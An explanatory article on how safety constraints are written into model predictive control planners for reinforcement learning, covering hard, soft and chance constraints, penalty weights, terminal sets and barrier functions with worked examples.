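# Safety constraints in model predictive control for reinforcement learning

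## What is model predictive control, and what can a safety constraint restrict?

Model predictive control (MPC) controls a machine or process by planning a short time ahead. A computer uses a model to predict where different courses of action would lead, carries out the start of the best one, and then plans again from the machine's new state. Engineers have used MPC since the 1980s in chemical plants and oil refineries, where a controller must adjust many valves and heaters at once while keeping temperatures and pressures within limits. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues write in their survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025; published in *Annual Reviews in Control* in 2026) that the ability to handle such limits, and several inputs together, historically justified the method's extra computation.

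Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. An agent that has learned a model of its surroundings can use MPC to plan with it, and its designers can write safety limits, called safety constraints, directly into the planning problem. A constraint on future states applies to the model's predictions of those states, so if the model is wrong, a plan that is safe in the model can be unsafe in the world.

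### One planning cycle

For a robot that delivers medicines in a hospital, the state describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, how fast it is moving and where the people around it are. An action is a command for the next fraction of a second, such as a pair of wheel speeds. The dynamics model predicts the next state from a state and an action. The reward is a number that scores each step, and it is higher when the robot makes progress towards the ward. Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed. A policy is any rule that assigns actions to states, such as a trained neural network or a planner that works out its action afresh each time.

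Each cycle of MPC begins with a measurement of the current state. The planner then generates candidate sequences of future actions and runs each through the dynamics model one step at a time, feeding each predicted state back in to obtain the next. The number of steps is the horizon. The planner adds up the reward along each predicted path and picks the sequence with the highest total. The robot carries out the first action of that sequence, the planner discards the rest, and the cycle starts over with a new measurement. Measuring again keeps prediction errors from accumulating from one plan to the next, although an error may already have put the robot in an unsafe state.

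*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes such a cycle on a real robot arm. A camera supplies the current image, and a second picture shows the desired result. A learned model predicts the features of the scene after a given sequence of hand movements. Features are the lists of numbers into which a neural network compresses an image. The planner chooses the sequence whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal picture. The arm makes one movement, and the planner begins again. In three reaching tasks, this brought the hand to within 4 cm of its goal.

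A single plan can take a lot of computation. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) compares learned models across four test environments, using a planner based on the cross-entropy method (CEM). The planner samples 300 candidate action sequences, keeps the best 30, and samples again around those. It runs 30 rounds of this, so each plan requires about 9,000 predicted futures. The horizon is five actions, each repeated for five time steps, and the agent completes the whole plan before it replans. This reduces the number of planning calls, but the agent goes 25 time steps without a correction.

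Written as a formula, with $s$ for the measured state, $H$ for the horizon, $f$ for the dynamics model and $r$ for the reward, the planning problem without constraints is

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} r(s_k,a_k) + V(s_H), \qquad s_0=s, \quad s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k).$$

The last term, $V(s_H)$, estimates the reward still to come after the plan ends. Many planners set it to zero, and Reiter and colleagues note that its accuracy matters less as the horizon grows. A safety constraint adds one line:

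$$c(s_k,a_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for every step } k \text{ of the plan}.$$

If the hospital robot has to stay at least half a metre away from people, then $c = 0.5 - d(s_k)$, where $d$ is the predicted distance in metres to the nearest person. The constraint reduces the set of candidate sequences the planner may choose from and leaves the reward unchanged. The best constrained plan can therefore never have a higher predicted score than the best unconstrained one. It can still turn out better in practice, because a collision may end the delivery.

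### What a constraint restricts, and how strictly

The simplest constraints restrict actions. A designer may cap the robot's wheel speed command or the force with which a gripper closes. The planner can check such a cap exactly because it chooses the actions itself and doesn't have to predict them. Some caps are meant to keep the model's predictions reliable rather than to protect people or equipment. In the experiments with V-JEPA 2, no single action could move the hand by more than about 13 cm, because larger movements were rare in the model's training data and its predictions for them were less trustworthy.

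Other constraints restrict predicted states. A robot vacuum cleaner should keep away from the top of the stairs, and the hospital robot should keep its distance from patients. Checking whether a plan meets these constraints depends on the model, and more so for later steps, because the predicted position at step ten is the result of ten predictions in a row.

A constraint can also restrict a total over time. Suppose the hospital robot may block the lift doors for no more than ten minutes in a shift. No single moment breaks that limit, and one plan usually covers only a few seconds of the shift, so the planner has to keep a running total. Reinforcement learning has its own framework for such limits, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

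How strictly to enforce a limit is a separate choice. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review covering both control theory and reinforcement learning, distinguishes three levels of safety. The strongest is the hard constraint, which requires $c \le 0$ at every step. In MPC, this excludes every candidate sequence with a predicted violation. The vacuum cleaner needs a hard constraint to keep it from falling down the stairs, because one fall is enough to destroy it.

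A chance constraint requires only that the condition hold with at least a stated probability $p$:

$$\Pr\big(c(s_k,a_k) \le 0\big) \ge p.$$

A robot lawnmower that uses satellite positioning cannot determine its location to the centimetre, but its planner can require a probability $p$ of, say, 95% that it stays on the lawn. If $p = 1$, this becomes a hard constraint. Brunke and colleagues define $p$ for each constraint at each step. If the errors at different steps were independent, a lawnmower with exactly a 95% chance of staying on the lawn at each step would have only about a 36% chance of staying on it for twenty steps in a row.

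A planner may break a soft constraint, but doing so lowers the plan's score. The planner replaces $c \le 0$ with $c \le \epsilon$, where the slack variable $\epsilon$ measures the excess, and subtracts a penalty for $\epsilon$ from the score. The hospital robot might have a soft speed limit in corridors, which it may exceed slightly to clear a doorway before a bed comes through. Brunke and colleagues put limits on expected total cost at the same level as soft constraints, the weakest of the three levels. Such a limit bounds an average, so a single run can exceed it.

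In practice, designers mix these forms. Limits on actions are typically hard, since a motor cannot exceed its maximum torque. Limits on states may be soft, because an outside push can move a robot past a state limit, and a hard limit might then leave no permitted candidate sequence. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a collision in autonomous driving or a breach of voltage limits in a power system. It adds that hard constraints require accurate models and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. Soft constraints suit preferences, exploration in simulation, and violations from which the system can recover, such as a small overshoot in speed.

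### Constraint or penalty in the reward

An easier way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to leave the planning problem unconstrained and subtract points from the reward. Suppose the hospital robot earns one point for every second it saves and loses five each time it passes within half a metre of a person. It will then take a shortcut past a patient that saves eight seconds, because it still gains three points. If the designer raises the penalty to ten, the robot will reject that shortcut but take another that saves twelve seconds. A hard constraint rules out both, however much time they save. A penalty lets the robot trade safety for speed, and it prevents every violation only if it exceeds the largest gain that any violation could bring, which the designer may not know.

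Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They write about training neural networks, but the same mathematics applies to a planner that maximises a weighted sum. One of their examples is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between $0$ and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$, which meets it exactly. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty means minimising $\cos x + w \sin x$ instead. For any weight $w$ below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, twice the limit. For any weight above 1, it is at $x = 0$, where $\sin x$ is zero but $\cos x$ is at its largest, so no weight gives $x = \pi/6$.

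The failure comes from non-convexity. A suitable weight exists in convex problems, where an optimiser can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Planning around obstacles is usually not convex, because a robot can pass a chair on the left or right but not through the middle.

Finding a weight also takes trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. A systematic search for the right penalty took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method needs one. This matters less for MPC, because a designer can change a planner's weights without retraining anything, though someone still has to run the robot and count the violations. Their point about accountability applies fully to MPC. Relaxing a half-metre limit to 40 cm visibly changes the safety requirement, but lowering a penalty weight can look like routine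 tuning.

They still consider penalties appropriate for preferences and for goals that designers want to trade off, and their criticism does not extend to classical penalty methods, which penalize only the amount by which a plan exceeds a stated limit. Soft constraints in MPC normally work this way. According to Reiter and colleagues, if the penalty has a suitable form and a high enough weight, the resulting plan meets every constraint whenever some plan can. A soft constraint with a high weight can therefore behave much like a hard one, while one with a low weight is open to the same trade-offs as the hospital robot's penalty.

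### What reinforcement learning makes harder

In a refinery, engineers can often derive the model from physics or fit it to careful measurements before the controller starts running. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn its model from its own experience or other recorded data, and it improves the model by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict well. Brunke and colleagues point out that some of those actions may be unsafe. The safety constraint is useful only if the model is good, but the agent may have to act before it has a good model.

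The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that most research on safe reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft constraint. According to the survey, the main advantage is that this approach doesn't need an explicit model, because the agent learns about safety through experience. That experience includes safety violations, which do little harm in a simulator but could do a great deal on a hospital ward.

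Learned models have become much better, but their errors still affect what robots do. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 types of robot and used them for planning in more than 50,000 test episodes. The models' prediction error correlated strongly with task success. In tasks that involved moving an object, only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping. With smaller models, the robot often opened it by accident and dropped the object. The tests measured task success, not safety constraints, but a constraint such as "do not drop the glass" would have to rely on the same predictions.

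Constraints are also harder to write when the model predicts features. Reiter and colleagues give the example of a vehicle with a speed limit, which is easy to write as a constraint when the model predicts speed in physical units. Features have no ready physical meaning, so a designer who wants a half-metre limit first needs a way to estimate distances from them, and those estimates can also be wrong.

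Reiter and colleagues describe MPC and reinforcement learning as having complementary strengths. MPC naturally includes constraints and can guarantee that they hold relative to its model, but it is slow because it solves a planning problem at every step. A trained network responds quickly but is hard to hold to a constraint. Their survey groups combinations of the two methods by MPC's role in the learning system.

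MPC can act as an expert that a network learns from. The network imitates the planner's actions, or the planner guides the agent's exploration during training. Afterwards, the network runs quickly without the planner. Because the network only approximates a planner that respected the constraints, some researchers test how often its actions differ from the planner's by more than a set amount. MPC can also be part of the critic, which estimates how good a state or action is while the agent learns.

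The planner checks constraints while the robot acts only if MPC is part of the deployed policy. In that case, learning may supply the dynamics model or the estimate $V$ of what follows the plan, or MPC may act as a safety filter on the output of a separately trained network. Learning can also adjust the planner's parameters to improve results in the real environment, even if this makes its model's predictions less accurate. Reiter and colleagues warn that this can make the planner less safe and harder to interpret, particularly if learning can freely change the model or the constraints.

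## How do hard and soft constraints change the planner's choice?

Replacing a hard constraint with a soft one can leave the planner's choice unchanged or lead the planner to break the limit, depending on the form and weight of the penalty.

### From the hard problem to the soft one

With a cost $\ell$ in place of the reward, the hard-constrained planning problem is

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \ell(s_k,a_k) - V(s_H)$$

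subject to

$$s_0=s, \quad s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k), \quad c(s_k)\le 0 \;\text{ for } k=1,\dots,H, \quad a_{\min}\le a_k\le a_{\max}.$$

The state limits start at step 1 because no action can change the state that the robot has just measured. To soften them, the designer gives each one a slack variable $\epsilon_k$ and adds a penalty to the cost:

$$\min_{a,\,\epsilon} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \ell(s_k,a_k) - V(s_H) + \sum_{k=1}^{H}\left(w\,\epsilon_k + \rho\,\epsilon_k^2\right), \qquad c(s_k)\le \epsilon_k, \quad \epsilon_k\ge 0.$$

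The model and the action limits stay the same. The weight $w$ sets a linear penalty on the slack, and $\rho$ sets a quadratic one. *BP-MPC* (Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros, 2023) also combines both, while many other designs use only one. If the hospital robot has to stay 0.5 m from people and a plan brings it to 0.4 m at one step, the slack at that step is 0.1. With $w=20$ and $\rho=100$, the penalty is $2+1=3$ points.

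The slack in the best plan always equals the constraint violation, since any more slack would increase the penalty with no benefit. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (Gracia, Krupa and colleagues, 2024) therefore leaves out the slack variables and adds the linear penalty $w\max(0,c)$ directly to the objective. This preserves a regular pattern in the equations, which the paper's solver uses to run faster.

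A designer can also cap the slack. *Flexible development and evaluation of machine-learning-supported optimal control and estimation methods* (Pohlodek, Morabito and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source toolbox that offers this option and penalises the square of each slack. A cap of 10 cm would add a hard limit of 40 cm to the robot's soft limit of 50 cm. Some situations could then again leave the planner with no allowed plan.

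### Why actuator limits stay hard

Suppose a patient steps out of a doorway and stops 30 cm from the robot. If the robot cannot back away to half a metre within one time step, every candidate action sequence breaks the hard limit at step 1, so the hard problem is infeasible and the solver has no action to return. In *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025) point out that a second controller must then take over. They expect infeasibility when a simple linear model controls a more complicated system, because of outside disturbances, model errors or errors in the estimated state. The softened problem still has a solution because it allows some slack at step 1, and the penalty favours plans that move the robot away from the patient.

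Actuator limits don't cause this difficulty, because the planner can always choose actions within them. Zuliani and colleagues note this when they soften only the state constraints. Softening an actuator limit could also make the plan wrong. If the plan relied on more torque than the robot's motors can deliver, the robot would brake less sharply than predicted.

Gracia and colleagues make a partial exception in both of their designs by keeping the limits on the first action hard and softening those on all later actions. The robot carries out only the first action before it plans again, so the motor never receives an impossible command. But a plan may rely on braking harder at step three than the brakes allow. In return, they can prove that the problem has a solution from every starting state, provided the horizon is long enough for the linear model to reach any state when its actions are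 unlimited. They ran the 2025 version on a Siemens industrial controller connected to a simulated chemical reactor, and it computed each action within a few seconds.

### A worked example

A problem with one variable is enough to compare the penalties. Let $x$ be the robot's speed in metres per second, with a preferred speed of 2 and a limit of 1:

$$\min_x \; (x-2)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x\le 1.$$

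The cost falls as $x$ rises towards 2, so the best permitted speed is $x=1$, at a cost of 1.

The Lagrange multiplier of a constraint is the rate at which the best achievable cost falls as the limit loosens. For a limit $b$ below 2, the best cost is $(b-2)^2$. Its slope at $b=1$ is $-2$, so the multiplier is 2. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.01 lowers the cost from 1 to 0.9801, a drop of 0.0199, which is close to $2\times 0.01$. The multiplier is also the smallest penalty per unit of violation at which breaking the limit no longer lowers the total cost.

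With a linear penalty, the planner minimises $(x-2)^2 + w\max(0,\,x-1)$. Above the limit, the slope of this function is $2(x-2)+w$, which is zero at

$$x = 2-\frac{w}{2}.$$

A weight of 1 gives $x=1.5$, and a weight of 2 gives $x=1$. For larger weights, the formula would give a speed below 1, where the penalty does not apply and the cost falls as $x$ rises. The minimum therefore stays at $x=1$ for every weight of 2 or more.

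With a quadratic penalty, the planner minimises $(x-2)^2+\rho\,(x-1)^2$ above the limit. Setting the slope $2(x-2)+2\rho(x-1)$ to zero gives

$$x = 1+\frac{1}{1+\rho}.$$

The violation is $1/(1+\rho)$, which shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero.

| Penalty weight | Speed with linear penalty | Speed with quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.333 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.1 |
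| 99 | 1 | 1.01 |

The difference comes from the slope of each penalty at the limit. The linear penalty adds $w$ per unit of excess, while the quadratic penalty adds almost nothing for a small excess because the square of a small number is tiny. Going slightly over the limit reduces the original objective at a rate of 2 per unit, so under a quadratic penalty a small enough violation always lowers the sum of the objective and the penalty.

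With both penalties, the violation is $(2-w)/(2+2\rho)$ if $w$ is below 2, and zero otherwise. The linear penalty determines whether the plan meets the limit exactly. When the planner cannot avoid large violations, the quadratic penalty increases disproportionately with their size.

### When both problems have the same solution

The same reasoning works for a whole plan with many constraints. Let $J(p)$ be the cost of a plan $p$ without penalties, and let $J^*$ be the lowest cost of any plan that meets every limit. In a convex problem, under standard technical conditions, there are multipliers $\lambda_i\ge 0$ such that

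$$J(p)+\sum_i \lambda_i\,c_i(p)\ge J^*$$

for every plan that follows the model and respects the actuator limits. Since each $c_i(p)$ is at most the slack $\epsilon_i$, adding a linear penalty gives

$$J(p)+w\sum_i \epsilon_i \;\ge\; J^*+\sum_i (w-\lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i.$$

If $w$ exceeds every multiplier, the last sum is positive for any plan that breaks a limit, so every such plan has an objective value above $J^*$. The best plan within the limits has no penalty and an objective value of $J^*$, so the soft problem has the same solution as the hard one. Control engineers call a penalty with this property "exact".

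Zuliani and colleagues' result for their planner requires the hard problem to have a solution and the linear weight to exceed the largest multiplier of the state constraints. Adding a quadratic term doesn't change the result, because it only adds a penalty to plans that break a limit. If the hard problem has no solution, the soft planner returns a compromise, and the relative weights determine which limits it breaks and by how much.

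Convexity also matters. Zuliani and colleagues make each planning problem convex by replacing the robot's dynamics with a linear approximation. In a nonconvex problem, such as driving around a chair, the multiplier measures only how much the robot would gain by passing a centimetre closer, not the much larger gain from a plan that goes straight through the chair. A weight slightly above the multiplier would stop the robot from passing closer, but the plan through the chair could still have the lowest total cost.

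### Why the right weight is hard to know

The multipliers depend on the measured state, which changes at every MPC cycle. If the preferred speed in the example is $g$ instead of 2, the multiplier is $2(g-1)$. A weight of 2 is just enough for $g=2$. If the robot falls behind schedule and its preferred speed rises to 6, the multiplier becomes 10, and the same weight lets it drive at 5, five times the limit. A designer who wants an exact penalty needs a weight above the largest multiplier in any state the robot may meet, but solving the hard-constrained problem gives the multipliers for only one state at a time.

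The required weight also depends on how the designer scales the rewards and constraints. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies every multiplier by ten. Measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres divides its multiplier by a hundred. If the agent keeps learning, each update of its estimate $V$ can also change the multipliers. Zuliani and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they tune the planner's cost by repeated simulation. Their changes can make the hard problem infeasible during tuning, so they soften its constraints and also penalise violations in the tuning objective.

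Designers can choose a penalty weight by testing several before deployment. In *A probabilistic validation approach for penalty function design*, Mammarella, Alamo and colleagues (2020) use one weight for all constraints and choose it from a finite list. They simulate the controller under randomly drawn disturbances and look for a weight that keeps the probability of violations within a stated limit. Gracia and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of test to several performance measures at once, such as the size of violations and the number of solver iterations.

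In the simplest version of their test, the designer compares new runs with the worst result among the simulated ones. The number of runs $N$ must satisfy

$$N\ge \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{MK}{\delta},$$

where $M$ is the number of candidate weights, $K$ the number of measures, $\eta$ the accepted chance that a new run will be worse than all the tested ones, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the test itself misleads. For ten weights, two measures, $\eta=5\%$ and $\delta=0.1\%$, 199 runs are enough. A hundred weights need only 245. The guarantee covers each measure separately, and it assumes that new runs come from the same conditions as the tests. A robot whose model changes through further learning would need new tests.

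### What very large weights do

Any weight above the threshold gives the same plan, but a very large one can make the problem harder to solve. In the example, a quadratic penalty multiplies the curvature of the cost in the penalised direction by $1+\rho$. If the planner also had to choose a second, unconstrained variable with the original curvature, a weight of 100,000 would make the cost curve about 100,000 times as sharply in one direction as in the other. A solver that simply follows the slope must take tiny steps to avoid overshooting in the steep direction, so it progresses very slowly in the flat one.

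The weight of a linear penalty matters even though the penalty adds no curvature. Gracia and colleagues warn that a large weight can increase the number of iterations when the hard problem is infeasible. Their solver corrects its answer repeatedly, and wherever the plan has to break a limit, those corrections must build up until they match the slope of the penalty, which can take longer when the penalty is steeper. If the weight is too small, the planner breaks limits that it could have met.

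Large penalty weights can also weaken guarantees of stability, meaning here that the system settles near its target and that a limited disturbance pushes it only a limited distance away. Stability proofs for MPC commonly treat the planner's lowest achievable cost as a measure of distance from the target and show that it falls at each step. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) applies this argument to soft constraints with quadratic penalties. The guaranteed fall depends on the ordinary cost of the state and does not increase with the penalty weight, but the possible rise after a disturbance grows with it. The proof therefore guarantees less resistance to the same disturbance as the weight increases. The actual system may still be stable, since the proof gives only a worst-case bound.

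Köhler and Zeilinger propose softening the starting point of the plan instead. The planner may start from a simulated state near the measured one, and its objective penalises the distance between them. The constraints on the simulated path stay hard, and the machine carries out the plan's first action. This works for systems that settle by themselves, such as a weight on a damped spring, because the real and simulated paths converge when both receive the same actions. Other systems need an additional stabilising controller, which may have to exceed the actuator limits temporarily. This seriously restricts the method's use on robots with firm motor limits.

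If $d_k$ is the distance by which the real state lies outside its limits at step $k$, their main bound on violations is

$$\sum_k d_k^2 \;\le\; C_1 D^2+\frac{C_2}{\mu}+C_3\sum_k \|z_k\|^2.$$

Here $D$ is the initial distance to the nearest state from which the hard problem has a solution, $\mu$ is the penalty weight and $z_k$ is the disturbance at step $k$. The constants do not depend on $\mu$, so increasing the weight does not worsen this bound. Their bound on the running cost does worsen, because it multiplies the effect of disturbances by $\mu$. Neither bound guarantees that the machine stays within its limits. Köhler and Zeilinger consider robust MPC better suited when violations are intolerable, provided the designer knows how large the disturbances can be.

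### A comparison of soft-constrained designs

Köhler and Zeilinger compared their method with three soft-constrained designs on a simulated weight attached to a spring and damper. All three soften the limits on position and velocity, but they treat the end of the plan differently:

- Soft-P keeps a hard terminal set, a region in which each plan must end.
- Soft-T enlarges that region by requiring it to respect only the actuator limits.
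- Soft-G has no terminal set. It relies on a cost for the final state that is about a million times larger than usual.

The simulations started from three points at increasing distances from the target. The hard problem was only just feasible from the nearest point, at distance 1. The costs below are percentages of the cost with the relaxed starting point, and the times are averages over 9,863 states from which the hard problem has a solution.

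| | Relaxed start | Soft-P | Soft-T | Soft-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost from distance 1 | 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 116.2% |
| Cost from distance 1.52 | 100% | no plan | 102.4% | 109.0% |
| Cost from distance 4 | 100% | no plan | no plan | 96.7% |
| Computing time per plan | 3.98 ms | 7.42 ms | 10.79 ms | 6.91 ms |

Near the target, Soft-P and Soft-T performed almost exactly like the hard-constrained planner. Their quadratic penalties are not exact, but a weight of 100,000 made violations negligible wherever the hard problem had a solution. Soft-P found no plan beyond a distance of about 1.02. Soft-G always found one, but at a higher cost except from the farthest point. From the middle distance, Soft-T and Soft-G reduced the violation by 5–8% compared with the relaxed start, so the method with the lowest cost did not have the smallest violation.

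The hard-constrained planner took 3.73 ms per plan, about half as long as Soft-P and a third as long as Soft-T. The additional slack variables slowed the soft-constrained planners, although Pohlodek and colleagues list faster computation among the usual reasons for softening constraints. The comparison included no disturbances and used only one penalty weight for the soft constraints, so it does not measure how stability changes as the weight grows.

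Köhler and Zeilinger added disturbances in a second simulation, in which pumps control the water levels in four connected tanks. For the first 50 steps, without disturbances, the hard, soft and relaxed-start planners followed the target almost equally well. Random disturbances then grew steadily until step 350. The hard planner soon became infeasible. The soft planner lasted longer, with some violations, but eventually became infeasible too, because its constraint on where each plan must end was still hard. The relaxed-start planner remained feasible throughout, although the water levels fluctuated and broke their limits.

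## Why can a plan that meets every constraint lead to a dead end?

A plan covers only a few steps, and its constraints apply only to those steps. A planner can therefore choose a sequence that stays within every limit but leaves the machine unable to avoid breaking one afterward, for example because it is moving too fast to stop. A cycle or two later, no plan meets every constraint, and the planning problem is infeasible. This can happen even with an exact model and hard constraints.

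### A cart that has to stop in time

A cart moves along a track. Its state consists of a position $p$ and a speed $v$, and its action $a$ at each step is $-1$, $0$ or $+1$:

$$p_{\text{next}}=p+v,\qquad v_{\text{next}}=v+a.$$

The cart starts at rest at position 0 and must keep its position $p$ at or below 10. Its planner looks two steps ahead and maximises the position at the end of the plan, which is $p+2v+a_0$, where $v$ is the current speed and $a_0$ is the first action. The second action affects only the final speed, so the planner always chooses the largest first action that the constraints permit.

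Under full braking from speed $v$, the cart travels another $v+(v-1)+\dots+1=v(v+1)/2$ units, which is 10 units from speed 4. The table shows the cart's position and speed under three planners.

| Step | No constraints | Limit on two predicted steps | Limit, and the plan must end where the cart can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, speed 0 | 0, speed 0 | 0, speed 0 |
| 1 | 0, speed 1 | 0, speed 1 | 0, speed 1 |
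| 2 | 1, speed 2 | 1, speed 2 | 1, speed 2 |
| 3 | 3, speed 3 | 3, speed 3 | 3, speed 3 |
| 4 | 6, speed 4 | 6, speed 4 (no feasible plan) | 6, speed 2 |
| 5 | 10, speed 5 | 10, speed 3 (full braking) | 8, speed 1 |
| 6 | 15, speed 6 | 13, speed 2 | 9, speed 1 |
| 7 | 21, speed 7 | 15, speed 1 | 10, speed 0 |
| 8 | 28, speed 8 | 16, speed 0 | 10, speed 0 |

Without constraints, the cart accelerates at every step and passes 10 at speed 5.

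The second planner applies the limit to both predicted positions. Its first four actions are still the same, because the cart can accelerate each time and be at 10 or less two steps later. The cart is then at position 6 with speed 4. Whatever it does, its next position will be 10 and the one after that at least 13, so no plan is feasible. Even with full braking, the cart stops at 16. The mistake was the fourth acceleration, three steps before the cart first broke the limit.

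The third planner also requires that the cart can still stop in time from the last state of the plan:

$$p_2+\frac{v_2(v_2+1)}{2}\le 10.$$

At position 3 and speed 3, accelerating would bring the cart to 10 with a speed of at least 3. Coasting would bring it to 9 with a speed of at least 2, and it could not stop before 12. Only braking twice is feasible. That plan ends at 8 with speed 1, from which the cart can stop at 9. The full action sequence is $+1,+1,+1,-1,-1,0,-1$, and the cart comes to rest at 10.

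### Terminal sets and invariant sets

The states that meet the third planner's extra condition form a terminal set. To rule out dead ends, a terminal set must lie within the state limits, and the machine must be able to remain in it. Control engineers call a set $C$ control invariant if every state in it has a permitted action that leads to another state in it:

$$\text{for every } s\in C \text{ there is a permitted } a \text{ with } f(s,a)\in C.$$

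The set of all states with $p\le 10$ fails this test, because it includes position 10 at speed 5. The cart's stopping set passes. One step of braking takes the cart to position $p+v$ and speed $v-1$, and its stopping point is then

$$p+v+\frac{(v-1)v}{2}=p+\frac{v(v+1)}{2},$$

the same as before. A cart in the set can therefore stay there by braking until it is at rest and then choosing $a=0$.

In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to robot arms. They consider the set of all states from which an arm can reach an equilibrium, a state it can hold indefinitely, within a given number of steps and without breaking a limit. This set is always control invariant. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible for robots because their dynamics are nonlinear.

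A simpler choice is to require every plan to end with the machine at rest. With a two-step horizon, the cart could then never exceed speed 1 and would need eleven steps instead of seven to reach 10. Lunardi and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on a simulated arm that had to reach a target near obstacles. With a horizon of 45 steps, the planner that had to end at rest never failed, but its objective value (lower is better) was always more than 30% above that of the best trajectory they could compute. Planners with larger, learned safe sets were about 15–18% above it, though they sometimes failed.

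The size of the terminal set also determines where the machine can start. According to the tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), the feasible starting states are the same for every horizon if the terminal set is the largest control-invariant set. If the terminal set is a single point, a longer horizon enlarges the set of feasible starting states because the machine has more time to reach it.

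### The proof of recursive feasibility

A control-invariant terminal set gives the planner recursive feasibility, which means that if it finds a feasible plan now, it will also have one at every later step. The proof constructs the next plan from the current one.

Suppose the planner has a feasible plan $a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}$ with predicted states $s_1,\dots,s_H$, and $s_H$ is in the terminal set. Let $\pi$ be a controller that keeps the machine in that set. For the cart, $\pi$ brakes until the cart is at rest and then does nothing. The machine carries out $a_0$ and, if the model is exact, arrives at $s_1$. The planner can now drop the executed action and append the safe controller's action:

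$$a_1,\;a_2,\;\dots,\;a_{H-1},\;\pi(s_H).$$

The states $s_2,\dots,s_H$ met the limits in the old plan and still do. The new final state is in the terminal set because $\pi$ keeps the machine there. The new plan is therefore feasible, and the same argument applies at every later step.

The planner may find a better plan than this shifted one. Suppose the plan made at position 6 is to brake twice. At position 8, the shifted plan is to brake once more and rest at 9, but the planner selects a plan to coast for one step and stop at 10.

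The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the same argument. It adds that if the terminal cost falls quickly enough under the safe controller, the planner's optimal cost falls at each step by at least the cost just incurred, which stability proofs require. The argument assumes an exact model and fixed constraints. The textbook warns that disturbances, errors in the estimated state, changing constraints and unfinished computations all need further analysis. For example, if someone puts a crate on the track at position 8, a cart that planned to stop at 10 may no longer have a feasible plan.

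### When a longer horizon is enough

With a three-step horizon, the cart avoids the dead end without a terminal set. At position 3 and speed 3, accelerating would take the cart to at least 13 by the third step, and coasting would take it to at least 11, so the planner has to brake.

A horizon is certainly long enough if it always leaves the cart time to take its first action and then stop completely. The length needed depends on the cart's speed. If the limit were at 1,000, a cart accelerating from rest could reach speed 31 and still stop in time, but stopping would take 31 steps. A planner that tried every action sequence would compare 9 sequences for two steps and more than 600 trillion for 31. Practical planners search more efficiently, but *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) notes that the computing burden of MPC still grows rapidly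 with the horizon.

For most robots, designers don't know in advance how long a horizon is needed to avoid dead ends. In simulations by Lunardi and colleagues (2026), the arm without a terminal set hit a joint limit or an obstacle in almost 70% of runs when its horizon was 15 steps of 5 ms. Some mathematical results give a sufficient length, but they either require the permitted states to be control invariant, at least near the target, or typically call for very long horizons, according to *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026).

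They propose giving extra weight to the cost of the last part of the plan. The plan has $N$ ordinary steps followed by a tail of $M$ steps, whose cost the planner multiplies by $\lambda$. Let $\Omega$ be the region around the target from which the best tail costs at most $\beta$, and let $d$ be the lowest cost of one step outside it. Perez and colleagues show that if the best plan is outside $\Omega$ after $N$ steps, it has been outside all along. It must then cost more than

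$$Nd+\lambda\beta.$$

If the best plan's cost is no higher than this bound, the plan must therefore reach $\Omega$, although no constraint requires it to. From every starting state where this is true, the planner is recursively feasible and brings the system to the target. Increasing $\lambda$ enlarges the region where the proof holds, without a longer horizon.

The proof requires a tail long enough that a planner using only the tail would make progress inside $\Omega$, and a cost that is zero at a target and positive everywhere else. The cart has no such cost because its objective is to get as far as possible, and many rewards in reinforcement learning have the same form. A terminal set does not place this condition on the reward.

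### Control barrier functions

A terminal set restricts only the end of a plan. A control barrier function (CBF) limits how quickly the machine may approach the edge of the safe set at each step. The function $h$ is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it, and the planner requires

$$h(s_{k+1})\ge \kappa\,h(s_k),\qquad 0\le\kappa<1.$$

If $h$ is 8 and $\kappa$ is 0.5, the next value must be at least 4, the one after that at least 2, and so on. The lower bound shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath, 2020) adds this condition to every step of an MPC plan. The paper writes the condition in terms of $\gamma=1-\kappa$, the largest fraction of $h$ that the robot may lose in one step.

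For the cart, a suitable function is the distance between its stopping point and the limit:

$$h(p,v)=10-p-\frac{v(v+1)}{2}.$$

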